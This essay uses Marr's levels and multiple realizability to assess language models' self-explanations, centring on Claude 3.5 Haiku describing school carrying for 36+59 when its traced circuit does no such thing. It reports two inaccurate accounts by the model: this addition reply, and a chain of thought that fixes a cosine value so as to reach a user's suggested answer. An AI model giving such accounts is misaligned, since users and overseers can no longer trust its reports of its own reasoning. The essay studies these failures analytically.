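# Marr's levels and multiple realizability as a guide to judging machine self-explanations

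## A model's account of a sum and the circuit that produced it

A self-explanation is a language model's statement, in ordinary language, of how or why it produced an output. The output comes from an enormous number of multiplications and additions inside a neural network, none of which resembles a reason. Researchers can now trace some of that arithmetic and check whether the model's statement matches it. The question of what counts as a match is older than these models. Psychologists and philosophers of mind have argued since the 1960s over how talk of a person's beliefs and reasons relates to talk of their neurons. Two ideas from that debate also apply to machines. David Marr's levels of analysis distinguish the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the parts it is made of. Multiple realizability is the thesis that different physical kinds can produce the same psychological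 kind.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic had released in October 2024. They asked it for 36+59, in one word, and it answered 95. They then asked for a brief explanation of how it had got that. The model answered with the method taught in schools, saying it had added the ones (6+9=15), "carried the 1", and added the tens (3+5+1=9). The researchers had already traced how the network arrives at 95 and found a different procedure.

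### How the network gets to 95

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs one new token at a time. To produce each token, it passes lists of numbers through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another's. The other layers, called multi-layer perceptrons, process the information at each position using many simple units called neurons. The values these units take for a given input are the model's activations.

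Single neurons are hard to interpret because a typical one responds to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore work with features, the units of a second network trained to stand in for the neurons. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something a person can name, such as the word "Dallas" or a number ending in 6. For addition, the researchers could determine unusually precisely what each feature responds to, because they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which ones activated it.

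*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on method, gives a fuller account of how the model adds 36 and 59. Features on the two numbers first pick out their last digits and rough sizes. These feed a rough path, a last-digit path and a third path of intermediate precision. On the rough path, features for adding something near 57 feed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for a sum near 92. On the last-digit path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a feature for that pair of endings, which feeds a feature for a sum ending in 5. Neither result determines the answer alone, but both push the model toward 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

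The features in the middle of each path work like entries in a memorized addition table, and Ameisen and colleagues explain why the network needs them. The input to a feature, before the threshold that decides whether it fires, is a weighted sum of contributions from the first number and from the second. If f(a, b) is that input, then f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4), because the same four contributions appear on both sides. A feature that fired for both 1+4 and 2+3, as a detector of sums equal to 5 should, would therefore also have to fire for 1+3 or 2+4, neither of which equals 5. So the network cannot get from two digits to their sum in one step and must first compute features for particular combinations of digits.

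This description includes no carry because the rough path adds whole magnitudes without splitting 36 into tens and ones.

The researchers draw such findings as an attribution graph. Its nodes are mainly the features active on one prompt, along with the input tokens and the likely outputs. Its arrows show how much each node contributes to the next. The researchers prune weak nodes and group similar features by hand. A circuit is the part of a network's computation that reproduces one behaviour and that researchers offer as an explanation of that behaviour. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) defines a circuit more strictly, as the minimal subgraph of the computation that executes a specific task.

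### Testing the graph by changing activations

A graph of this kind is a hypothesis, which researchers test by altering the original model's activations and checking whether the effects match the graph. Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6. The whole last-digit path weakened, the features for a sum near 92 stayed mostly intact, and the model confidently output 98, which ends in the same digit as 9+9. When they did the same to the features for a number ending in 9, the model output 91, though by the same logic it should have output 92. The researchers warn against reading much into such numbers.

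The 98 would not rule out carrying in any case, since the school method also gives 98 for 39+59. The better evidence is that the estimate of the sum's size survived when the last-digit path was suppressed, whereas in the school method the tens digit depends on the carry from the ones.

An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, is a more specific test. Researchers run the model on a second input, record an internal state, and substitute it for the corresponding state while the model processes the first input. Lindsey and colleagues do a version of this with features. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers Austin. When they suppress the Texas features and activate the California features, which they found using a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answers Sacramento.

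The researchers also swapped features from the addition table in text that didn't ask for a sum. The feature for a 6 and a 9 fires in some academic citations because adding a journal's volume number to the year before its founding gives the volume's year. For example, volume 36 of a journal counted from 1959 appeared in 1995. Replacing that feature with the one for two 9s changed the model's predicted year from 1995 to 1998. This is decent evidence that the feature is labeled correctly and that the model uses it well beyond arithmetic exercises.

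Other groups have used activation swaps to test how other models handle the carry. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) studied models with separate circuits for each digit position. They replaced the tens-digit activations for 347+231=578 with those from 347+482=829. The answer should be 528 if the swap transfers only the tens digit, or 628 if it also transfers the carry. They conclude that the digit circuits work largely independently and that other mechanisms probably handle the carry.

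Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, patched activations between pairs of sums that differed in one incoming carry, chosen so that a successful swap would change exactly one digit of the answer. In 64 pairs, the patch never produced the complete predicted answer. Simple classifiers could still read the carry from the activations, and Dalton acknowledges that the patches may have been applied in the wrong places. These results don't necessarily apply to Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they show that "carried the 1" is a testable claim, and that finding a carry in the activations is easier than showing that the model uses it.

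### An explanation given after the answer

Lindsey and colleagues wondered whether the model could describe its own heuristics, and their comment on its reply is "Apparently not!" They explain the mismatch by saying that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do sums separately, through backpropagation. This procedure repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to improve its prediction of the next token, and the resulting method need not resemble the textbook one. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, offers the same explanation but hedges it with "may". The hedge seems right because, although the explanation is plausible, neither publication reports an experiment on how the model came to explain sums as it does.

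The model had already produced the answer, 95, when it wrote its explanation about carrying, so the explanation cannot have helped produce the answer. With 36, 59 and 95 all in the conversation, the model could have written the explanation just by describing how such sums are usually done.

Chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes on the way to an answer, differs because each token becomes input for the tokens that follow, so a written carry can be part of the calculation. Dalton tested this in a model with 7 billion parameters by blocking its attention to parts of its own written working. In the final version of the model, blocking both the sentence that computed a carry and the sentence that used it changed the corresponding digit more often than blocking two random sentences did. Blocking only the sentence that used the carry had little more effect than blocking one random sentence,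 presumably because the model could recover the carry from the line before. Blocking both sentences also changed other digits, so the effect is not purely due to the carry.

Steps written before an answer can still misdescribe how the model reached it. Lindsey and colleagues compared two problems. For the square root of 0.64, the graph showed the model computing the square root of 64, in line with its written steps. The other problem required the cosine of 23423, which the model cannot compute directly, and the prompt mentioned that the user had got 4 as the answer to the whole problem. The model's next step would be to multiply by 5, so it wrote 0.8 for the cosine because 0.8 times 5 is 4. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model's written reasoning changed to reach the new one.

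*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the 36+59 reply among the failures of chain of thought. Strictly, the reply is an explanation given after the answer. This matters because evidence that written steps influence an answer, such as Dalton's, is not evidence about a statement that comes later.

### The mechanism is also a description

The graph is an imperfect standard for judging the model's reply, because it describes a replacement model in which 30 million features stand in for the neurons of the multi-layer perceptrons. In Haiku, the replacement's normalized reconstruction error is about 22%. The researchers add "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, to make the two models' outputs agree on the prompt being studied. They copy the attention patterns from the original model without explaining them. Pruning typically removes nine in ten nodes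 and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. Lindsey and colleagues say that they get satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even the successful graphs capture a small fraction of what the model is doing.

Researchers also choose the labels. Ameisen and colleagues admit that they thought one feature was for sums ending in 5, until they saw from plots of all 10,000 sums that it was for adding a 6 and a 9. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes addition in another model, Llama-3.1-8B, in different terms. The network places numbers on circles of several sizes, and no single circle is enough to identify a number. On the circle that repeats every 5, the number 14 has the same position as 4, 9 and 19, and the circle that repeats every 20 distinguishes them. On this account, "the addition circuit" is shorthand for several computations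 running in parallel.

The graph is still better supported than the model's reply, because the researchers tested the graph by intervening on the model, and it mostly passed. But comparing the two means comparing descriptions that each leave a great deal out, and a second circuit might fit the same behaviour.

### False, incomplete, or about something else

Published readings of the reply differ. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey, the first author of the study of Haiku, treats models' accounts of their own calculations as a case of inaccurate self-report. Barez and colleagues are milder. They classify the sum under "latent shortcuts" and fault the explanation for leaving out the table lookups, but they call explanations of this class "lossy, not false". However, the reply also describes a carry that the published circuit lacks, so omission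 does not account for the whole mismatch.

"I added the ones and carried the 1" might describe the steps the network ran, or it might explain why 95 is the right answer, much as a person who simply saw the answer might still justify it column by column. The reply even partly matches the circuit, since in both a 6 and a 9 give a final 5. The mismatch elsewhere might mean that the reply is false, or that someone has compared descriptions at different levels. Which it is depends on whether the reply describes the network's steps or justifies the answer, and Marr's levels are one way to tell these apart.

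A report can be accurate without being grounded. It is accurate if its content is true of the process, however the speaker came by it, and grounded if the state or process it describes caused it. Lindsey's test for grounding is whether the description would have changed accordingly if the internal state had been different. A model that describes itself as a transformer-based language model may be accurate but ungrounded, because it learned the phrase in training and did not inspect its own architecture.

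Accuracy and grounding can be separated in the same way for the sum. If a model did add column by column, but gave the same reply because it had read the same textbooks, its report would be accurate but ungrounded. If the two-courses-of-learning explanation is right, Haiku would have written the same sentence about carrying regardless of which circuit it had, so the sentence is ungrounded whether or not one judges it accurate. The study does not settle whether the sentence is ungrounded. Lindsey and colleagues repeated their tracing on the conversational version of the question and found the same features, but they traced back from the token 95 and report no graph for the words of the explanation.

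Much of the literature blurs the distinction with the word "faithful". *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) separates the two properties, but uses "faithfulness" for accuracy alone. It calls the other property "grounding" and reserves "introspection" for reports that have both. For Barez and colleagues, a faithful explanation gives a correct causal abstraction, roughly a simplified causal model that gets the important causes right, and the conclusion must causally depend on the reasoning. That dependence runs from the words to the answer, the opposite direction from grounding, so an explanation given after the answer can never satisfy it.

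*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a different criterion, which is whether the explanation helps an observer predict how the model will behave on related inputs. An explanation could meet this criterion without correctly describing the mechanism. Someone who believed that Haiku carries digits when it adds would correctly predict its answer of 95, and its answers to most other sums.

Researchers also describe circuits as faithful, often meaning that a circuit reproduces the whole model's behaviour when it runs alone. Ameisen and colleagues call something close to that "sufficiency", and reserve "mechanistic faithfulness" for the requirement that disturbing the replacement model has the same effects as disturbing the original.

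Even researchers who agree on a definition of faithfulness have to measure it indirectly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's underlying reasoning, and notes that researchers assess it only through proxies, each with its own assumptions. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work in which different measures gave different results on the same data. Two papers can therefore agree on what the model did but disagree on whether the same explanation is faithful.

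## Marr's three levels and the kind of claim a report makes

Marr developed his levels because he was disappointed with explanations based on neurons alone. In 1969 he had published a theory that treated the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps in learning motor skills, as a very large and rather simple memory. He later wrote that even if this theory was right, it did not explain how to program a mechanical arm. He had a similar complaint about recordings from single cells in the visual system. Finding a "grandmother cell", a neuron that fires only when one's grandmother comes into view, would show that it exists, but not why the brain has one or how other cells combine to produce it. He gives this account in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of *Vision* (1982).

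The levels predate the book. Tomaso Poggio, who worked them out with Marr in the spring of 1976, recalls that they started from an earlier paper on the fly's visual system, which distinguished cells and circuits, algorithms, and behaviour. Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation because he wanted to know what problem a system solves and why that is the right problem, as well as what the system does.

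Two 1976 papers, Marr's *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* and Marr and Poggio's *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, list four levels and call them "nearly independent". The lowest level covers basic components such as transistors and synapses. The second covers mechanisms such as adders and memories, the third covers algorithms, and the highest covers the theory of the whole computation. Marr's book has three levels and no separate level for mechanisms.

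### The cash register

Marr explains the three levels with a supermarket cash register. The computational level covers what the machine does and why. The register does addition, which takes a pair of numbers to a single number and has the same properties whether the numbers are in Arabic, Roman or binary notation. It adds rather than multiplies because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing and leave the price of anything else unchanged. The order of the goods should not matter. Paying for the goods in two piles should cost the same as paying for them all at once. Buying something and returning it should cost nothing overall. Marr says it is a theorem that these conditions define addition.

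Marr's four conditions don't strictly single out addition. A till that combined prices a and b into the cube root of a³+b³ would meet all four and charge $1.26 for two one-dollar items. For prices in whole cents, the argument works if we also require that a one-cent item raise the bill by one cent. The gap doesn't affect Marr's point that we can work out from the task which function a device should compute, before opening the device.

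The algorithmic level covers how the machine does the computation, which takes a representation for the numbers and a procedure for getting from inputs to output. For Marr, a representation is a formal system that makes some information explicit at the expense of other information. Writing thirty-seven as 37 makes its breakdown into powers of ten explicit, while writing it as 100101 does the same for powers of two. With Arabic numerals, it is easy to see whether a number is a power of ten but harder to see whether it is a power of two. For the cash register, Marr chooses Arabic numerals and the usual rule of adding the least significant digits first and "carrying" if the sum exceeds 9. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave this same method when asked how it had added 36 and 59.

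The implementation level covers the physical device. A child who adds from right to left and carries may be using the same algorithm as the till, although the child's brain runs it on neurons and the till runs it on wires and transistors. Marr's more extreme case is a computer built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set for children, that plays tic-tac-toe by a standard unbeatable method.

### Why the levels are only loosely connected

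Marr describes the levels as "coupled, but only loosely" because each level leaves many options open at the next. His 1976 paper gives the example of the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies. One algorithm for it, the fast Fourier transform, works serially and suits a machine with digital adders and memory. Another works in parallel, using a laser and photographic plates. Both compute the same function, so knowing the function is not enough to identify the algorithm.

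The levels are still partly coupled. *Vision* ends with an imaginary conversation in which a sceptic asks whether they are really independent, and Marr answers "Not really". He says the task alone determines the computational theory, but the algorithm depends on both the task and the hardware. Brains can easily grow connections in three dimensions, which favours parallel methods, while conventional chips favour serial ones. Haiku's addition table shows the same dependence, since its designers chose an architecture that prevents a single feature from detecting a sum directly.

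The sceptic then raises a harder problem. Neurons may not be able to carry out the best theory of a task easily, so the brain may make do with an inferior version. Marr agrees that this can happen, and thinks it has happened with how people infer an object's shape from its shading. An analyst who starts from the ideal task may therefore describe a function that the system only approximates. This is a reason to check even the claim that a language model performs addition.

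Because the levels are only loosely coupled, evidence about one does not necessarily settle questions about another. Some phenomena belong mainly to one level. The afterimage of a light bulb is explained by the physical mechanism of the eye, whereas the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations, also calls for an explanation in terms of the two three-dimensional shapes that fit the drawing. Someone can also be right at one level and wrong at the next. Marr and Poggio proposed an algorithm for how the brain combines the views of the two eyes, then concluded, mainly from experiments on what people perceive, that the brain does not use it. They replaced the algorithm but kept their theory of the task. In the same way, a model can correctly report which problem it solved and be wrong about the procedure it used.

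Marr thought that experiments on perception were good evidence about algorithms because different algorithms fail in different ways under strain. The same reasoning applies to addition. A child who forgets to carry will answer 85 instead of 95 for 36+59, and can make that mistake only when a sum requires carrying. A system that estimates the total and works out the last digit separately could answer 85 or 105, and could equally be out by ten on 32+51, which requires no carrying. In principle, we could tell the two apart from enough wrong answers, without looking inside.

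Marr was more guarded about evidence from inside a system. He advised "extreme caution" in inferring algorithms from recordings of neurons, particularly before knowing what information the system needs to represent. He also remarked that anyone who probed single elements of an ordinary computer would be unlikely to work out what a given element was doing.

### A microprocessor studied as if it were a brain

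Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried more or less that experiment. They studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its wiring, including 3,510 switching transistors. Jonas and Kording could therefore simulate it exactly, record every transistor and damage any part. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". Engineers already know how the chip works, so the researchers could check what standard neuroscience methods found against that knowledge.

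One method was the lesion study, in which a neuroscientist infers the function of a brain area from what goes wrong without it. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. The damage made no difference for 1,565 transistors, stopped all three games for 1,560, stopped two for 200, and stopped just one for 186. (These counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) Each transistor in the last group helps to carry out some simple function, such as adding two bits, that one game happens to need in its opening moments and the others do not. A naive reader might wrongly conclude that some of these transistors are specialised for Donkey Kong.

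Recordings of the chip's activity were misleading in a different way. A few transistors switched at a rate that tracked the brightness of the pixel the game had most recently drawn, much as some visual neurons respond to a particular stimulus. The researchers displayed five of these transistors and knew that none had a direct role in setting brightness. Activity averaged over regions of the chip showed rhythms like those of real brains, but on the chip these are by-products of the computation. A statistical test of which regions influence which found some true connections, such as the effect of the registers (small stores for numbers in use) on the accumulator (which holds results), but in the game Pitfall it missed an obvious connection in the reverse direction. When the researchers reduced the activity of all the transistors to six components, some matched the chip's clock and one matched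 its read-write signal. Those signals are real, but finding them explains little about how the chip processes information.

Jonas and Kording conclude that these methods find structure in the data without recovering the hierarchy of functions that an engineering student learns. They acknowledge that the chip differs from a brain in many ways, and they describe their use of each method as naive. They also think the experiment's design was part of the problem. Lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation, and they could have looked for an adder if they had known in advance that processors contain them.

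The researchers who traced Haiku's addition had both of those advantages, since they isolated one operation and knew what addition is. The failure on the chip is therefore a weak reason to doubt the addition circuit, though the researchers mislabelled one feature at first, which shows that a component's activity can mislead. The failure is a stronger reason for doubt where nobody has a theory of the task. We have no equivalent of Marr's shopping conditions for deciding whether to refuse a request or for choosing a metaphor, so a researcher who tries to infer an algorithm from the activations in those cases is closer to Jonas and Kording's position.

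Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, draw a different lesson from the chip. They argue that the researchers who studied it failed to use the regular ways of manipulating such a system, and that the obvious way to manipulate a language model is through language. They mean controlled experiments on prompts and outputs, which are closer to Marr's experiments on perception than to asking a model how it did something.

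### Levels inside levels

The chip also shows a difficulty with Marr's scheme. Its arithmetic unit contains a byte-wide adder made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Each one-bit adder takes in two bits and outputs a result and a carry signal. Carrying is part of the algorithm in an explanation of how the byte-wide adder adds, but in an explanation of how the console runs Donkey Kong, the whole adder, including its carrying, is hardware. Marr's three questions apply again at each step down, because we can ask of every component what it does, how it does it and what physically carries it out.

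Whether a description is algorithmic therefore depends on the chosen task. When a user asks Haiku for 36+59, "I added the numbers" states the problem. When Haiku adds a journal's volume number to a year to predict the date of a citation, the same words would describe one step in a different task. So one has to identify the task a report is about before judging the report. This is easy for the addition report because the user's question specifies the task.

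The boundaries between levels are also partly a matter of choice. Marr drew them differently in 1976 and 1982. In the dialogue he says that an acceptable description of what the retina does depends on one's point of view. He was content with a formula for the filtering the retina applies to an image. A physiologist would want to know how the cells compute it, and a chemist who studies receptors might not see what the formula had to do with the retina. Marr thought all of them must eventually get an answer.

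### The levels applied to language models

Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, use Marr's levels to organise methods from cognitive science by level. At the computational level, they start from the training objective, the one thing about these models that people do specify. A model trained to predict the next token should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where how common it is ought to be irrelevant. They report that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% when it was 29. The number 30 presumably appears more often in ordinary writing.

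This complicates the idea that claims at the computational level are the safe ones. If that model had said "I counted the letters", it would have named the problem the user set. But a number's popularity would not affect the answers of a system that simply counted. The model was solving a problem that overlaps with counting but differs from it when the correct answer is an unpopular number.

Ku and colleagues also adapt Marr's cash register example. Marr matched what shoppers expect to the laws of addition, and Ku and colleagues compare GPT-4's judgments with the laws of probability. The probability that an event happens and the probability that it doesn't should add up to 1, but GPT-4's judgments systematically failed to satisfy such identities. One could similarly test whether a model adds, for example by checking that it gives the same answer to 36+59 and 59+36.

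Ku and colleagues borrow from psychology to study the algorithmic level. When language models rate how similar two musical notes are, their ratings, like people's, fall as the notes move apart and rise again at an octave. A researcher can infer from a table of these ratings that the model represents pitch as a kind of spiral. Ku and colleagues place circuits and activation patching at the implementation level, alongside recordings from single neurons. But they also say that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation, and that explanations of such systems may cross it.

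Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, goes further and calls the scheme a "leaky abstraction" when applied to these models. This is a programmer's term for a simplification that exposes details it was supposed to hide. She writes that the boundary between levels tends to be "a choice that needs to be argued for". She still finds the levels useful and proposes treating them pragmatically.

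Circuits illustrate her point. If the implementation is the network's neurons and layers, circuits belong at the implementation level, where Ku and colleagues place them. If the implementation is the graphics chips that do the multiplying, circuits belong at the algorithmic level. A workable approach is to divide the description of a circuit between the two levels. Which features sit in which layer is part of the implementation, while what those features represent and how one leads to the next are part of the algorithm. An attribution graph contains both kinds of information.

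### Sorting a report by its wording

The wording of a self-explanation largely determines which of Marr's levels its claim is about. "I wanted the total" is a claim about the computational level, "I carried the 1" is about the algorithm, and "Layer 18 did it" is about implementation. In *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) recommend that researchers sort their own claims in a similar way, by saying whether their main claim is that a model can complete sentences grammatically, that it first finds the subject and then matches the verb to it, or that a particular set of neurons encodes whether the subject is singular or plural.

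Each kind of claim needs different evidence. "I wanted the total" is true only if the system's behaviour fits addition across many inputs and its purpose was to get the sum. The word "wanted" also implies a mental state, which Marr's scheme doesn't cover. "I carried the 1" is true only if something in the process represents a carry and the tens digit depends on it. "Layer 18 did it" sounds the most scientific but is the easiest to misjudge. Disabling layer 18 might well destroy the answer, just as damaging any one of 1,560 transistors stopped every game, but this would show only that the answer needs the layer.

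Read as a claim about the algorithm, "I just knew" means that there were no intermediate steps, though it may sound like a refusal to explain. That claim would be false of Haiku's sum, where the network computes a rough size and a last digit along the way. "I worked it out" fits almost any procedure, so a checker should probably record it as making no testable claim about the procedure.

An algorithmic claim covers the representation as well as the steps. Suppose a binary adder could report how it added 36 and 59 to get 95. In binary, 36 is 100100, 59 is 111011 and the sum is 1011111. There is exactly one carry, from the 32s column to the 64s column. "I carried the 1" would therefore be true, but "I added 6 and 9" would be false, since the digits 6 and 9 appear nowhere in the machine. One sentence can contain both a true claim and a false one about the same procedure, so a reader has to check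 each clause separately.

### The addition report, clause by clause

The table sets each part of Haiku's reply against the circuit that Lindsey and colleagues published.

| Part of the reply | Level | Counterpart in the circuit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The total is 95 | Computational | The network outputs 95 | True |
| "Added the ones (6+9=15)" | Algorithmic | Features for the endings 6 and 9 lead to one for a sum ending in 5 | Partly right |
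| "Carried the 1" | Algorithmic | None | False |
| "Added the tens (3+5+1=9)" | Algorithmic | None; the rough path adds whole magnitudes | False |

The claim about the total needs a little more support than one correct answer, because a device that always printed 95 would also have been right. The plots of all 10,000 sums and the citation experiment are reasonably good evidence for it. The claim doesn't depend on whether Haiku adds larger numbers reliably, because the report was about this sum.

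The clause about the ones is right about the final 5. The network looks the pair up in something like a memorised table, but most adults also remember that 6+9 is 15, and we still say that they added. The number 15 is harder to support, because the next feature on the path stands for any sum ending in 5, including 5, 15 and 95. In Marr's terms, the final digit is explicit and the 15 is not. Someone who knew that the feature for the pair was active could work out that the ones make 15, but the published circuit has no step that does this, and the 1 to be carried would have come from that step.

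The circuit also has no step that adds 3 and 5, since the rough path never separates out the tens. The reply is wrong about the order too. The school method has to add the ones first because the sum of the tens depends on the carry, whereas the circuit's paths run in parallel. Marr specifically places the distinction between serial and parallel at the level of the algorithm, so this difference is not just a detail of the hardware.

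These verdicts depend on the graph, which leaves much of the network's activity unexplained. The evidence so far is against a carry, but there could be one in the activity that nobody has interpreted. Finding it would take interventions aimed at the carry itself. If researchers found one that affected the tens digit, the verdict on that clause would change.

### Does a difference of level excuse the reply?

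The model's explanation conflicts with the researchers' because both are at Marr's algorithmic level. Carrying is an algorithm, and so is combining a rough path with a last-digit path. Both describe how the network got from 36 and 59 to 95, and they differ. If the model had said only "I added them", its claim would have been at a different level from the researchers', and nobody could refute it by pointing out that the network contains no plus sign.

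Classifying circuits as implementation, as Ku and colleagues do, does not help either. The levels still have to be consistent with each other, as He and colleagues point out. An implementation of the carrying method must contain something that does the carrying, whatever it is made of. The child and the till both do. If nothing in the network does the carrying, then the network does not implement the method, and a report that it did is false whichever level we assign the circuit to.

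A cleverer defence counts any source of the extra ten as a carry, but this makes the word too loose to describe what the network did. The tens digits, 3 and 5, add up to 8, and the answer begins with a 9. In Haiku the extra ten comes from the rough estimate, which is close enough to 95 to rule out 85. If that is a carry, then every system that gets the sum right has carried, including one that counts to 95 on pebbles, and the word describes only a fact about 36, 59 and decimal notation. Someone might still argue that Haiku follows the carrying rule tacitly, without a separate step for it. Whether that is right depends on what tacit knowledge requires of a system's parts.

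The best defense of the reply is that it justifies the answer rather than describing how it was reached. People who ask "How did you get that?" often want to be shown that the answer is right. If a pupil simply saw the answer but explained it by going through the columns, few teachers would call that a lie. As a justification, the reply is fully correct and gives users what they need to check the sum. It is close to the "why" half of Marr's computational level, since it concerns what the right output is and would hold for any device.

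This defence only partly excuses the reply, because the user had asked how the model got the answer, and the model described in the first person and the past tense what it had added and carried. A justification that holds for any device also gives no information about this one, so anyone who accepts the defence can't use the reply to learn how Haiku adds or which mistakes to expect from it. If the model had written "the ones make 15, so carry 1 to the tens", without claiming to have done so, every clause would have been true, but the user would have learned nothing about the network.

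## Multiple realizability and the case for autonomous psychological explanation

Marr's child and cash register both carry the 1, but on different hardware. Marr used this loose connection between levels to divide up the work of explaining a system. Philosophers had already drawn a stronger conclusion from such cases. They argued that if quite different physical states can produce the same psychological state, we should not expect to translate psychology into talk of neurons, and a psychological explanation can be good without such a translation. Philosophers call this the autonomy of psychology. It matters for self-explanations because anyone who checks a machine's statement about itself against a circuit has to know how many different circuits would make it true.

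### Pain in a human and an octopus

The argument began as an objection to the mind–brain identity theory of the 1950s, which held that sensations are brain processes the way water is H2O. As Polger (2024) explains in *Multiple Realizability*, that comparison implies a one-to-one match, since all water is H2O and all H2O is water. Philosophers usually wrote "C-fibre firing" for whatever brain state pain would turn out to be.

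Hilary Putnam published his objection to the identity theory in 1967 and reprinted it as *The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975). He considered whether pain is a brain state an empirical question, and he thought the answer was probably no. But he rejected some philosophers' argument that pain can't be a brain state because people know they are in pain without knowing anything about their brains. Putnam replied that people also know a stove is hot without knowing about molecules, and yet temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy.

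His reason was that the identity theorist must find a physical-chemical state that every creature in pain is in, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses would all have to share it, as would any extraterrestrials that feel pain. Putnam admitted that this could happen, since the eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately, from different kinds of cells, and ended up with almost the same structure. But he called the idea "an ambitious hypothesis", and it is more ambitious still because the theory covers every psychological state. If even one state, such as hunger, corresponds to different brain states in an octopus and a mammal, the theory is false.

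The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* sets the argument out in roughly this form:

1. Distinct physical kinds can realize at least some mental kinds.
2. If distinct physical kinds can realize a mental kind, then that mental kind is not identical to any one of them.
3. So at least some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind.

The argument is valid, and its second premise follows from what identity means. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* compares a mass of 1 kilogram with a mass of 2.2 pounds. If these are the same property, nothing can have one without the other. So if pain could occur even once without C-fibre firing, pain is not C-fibre firing. Most of the dispute is therefore about the first premise. The mere possibility of a Martian that feels pain without C-fibre firing is enough to refute the identity,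 but whether the animals and machines we can study actually differ in this way is a question for biology and engineering.

Putnam himself proposed that pain is a functional state, defined by its relations to the organism's inputs, outputs and other states, whatever it consists of physically. He described such states with a machine table, a format borrowed from computing that lists the probability of each next state and output for every combination of internal state and sensory input. For example, a table might specify that a system in state 13 that receives input 7 produces output 32 and enters state 3. A brain realizes the table if its physical states follow one another as the table prescribes, and a silicon device could realize the same table.

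Putnam used behaviour to argue that animals share functional states. We call an animal thirsty only if it tries to drink and stops when it has had enough, so all the animals we call thirsty will at least seem to have a roughly similar organization. He thought similar behaviour gives us some reason to suspect similar functional organization, but much less reason to suspect similar physical details. Even the inference to functional organization can fail, since Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the same answer to 36+59 as a pupil who carries the one, but reaches it by different steps.

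### Why a list of realizers is not a kind

An identity theorist's obvious reply is to define a new physical state, "the octopus state or the mammal state", and identify pain with it. Putnam dismissed this as ad hoc without arguing the point. Fodor (1974) supplied an argument in *Special Sciences* and extended it from psychology to every science above physics.

Jerry Fodor agreed with the reductionists that every event a science covers is a physical event, a view he called token physicalism. Type physicalism is the stronger claim that every property in the laws of any science is a physical property. A token is a single occurrence, and a type is what several occurrences have in common. When two people believe that it will rain, there are two tokens of one type of belief. Token physicalism requires each of these beliefs to be a physical event but leaves open whether they are physical events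 of the same kind.

Reductionism, as Fodor defines it, needs more. Suppose psychology has a law that situations of kind S₁ bring about situations of kind S₂. To reduce this law to physics, we need a physical law, P₁ → P₂, and two "bridge laws" that connect the vocabularies:

- S₁ ↔ P₁
- S₂ ↔ P₂

The psychological law then follows from the physical one, since we can go from S₁ to P₁, from P₁ to P₂, and from P₂ to S₂. Each bridge law has to hold in both directions and as a law of nature, so it must cover every possible case of S₁ as well as the actual ones.

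Fodor doubted that such bridge laws exist, and his main example came from economics. If Gresham's law is true, people spend bad money and keep good money when both circulate. They can pay with wampum beads, banknotes or cheques. Each payment is a physical event, but a physical description that covered them all would be "wildly disjunctive", an enormous list joined by "or". An immortal physicist who had watched the whole history of the universe could perhaps compile the list, but it would still leave out the forms of money that people might have used and never did.

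The list also fails to pick out a natural kind, which for Fodor is roughly a category that appears in a science's laws. A description can be true of many events without picking out a natural kind. For example, many things have been moved to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, but no science has a law about such events. Fodor admits that he explains kinds by laws and laws by kinds, and that he doesn't know how to avoid this circularity.

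A reductionist can object that the generalization linking the two lists is a law because the links between their members are laws. If each physical realizer of S₁ leads by law to some realizer of S₂, then anything on the first list does lead to something on the second. Fodor replies that a true generalization built this way need not be a law. It is a law that sunlight on green plants causes carbohydrate synthesis, and a law that friction causes heat. He does not think it is a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction causes either carbohydrate synthesis or heat. This seems right, because experiments on friction give us no reason to expect anything about plants. Fodor concedes that nobody is forced to agree, but anyone who counts the combined statement as a law will need a different account of natural kinds.

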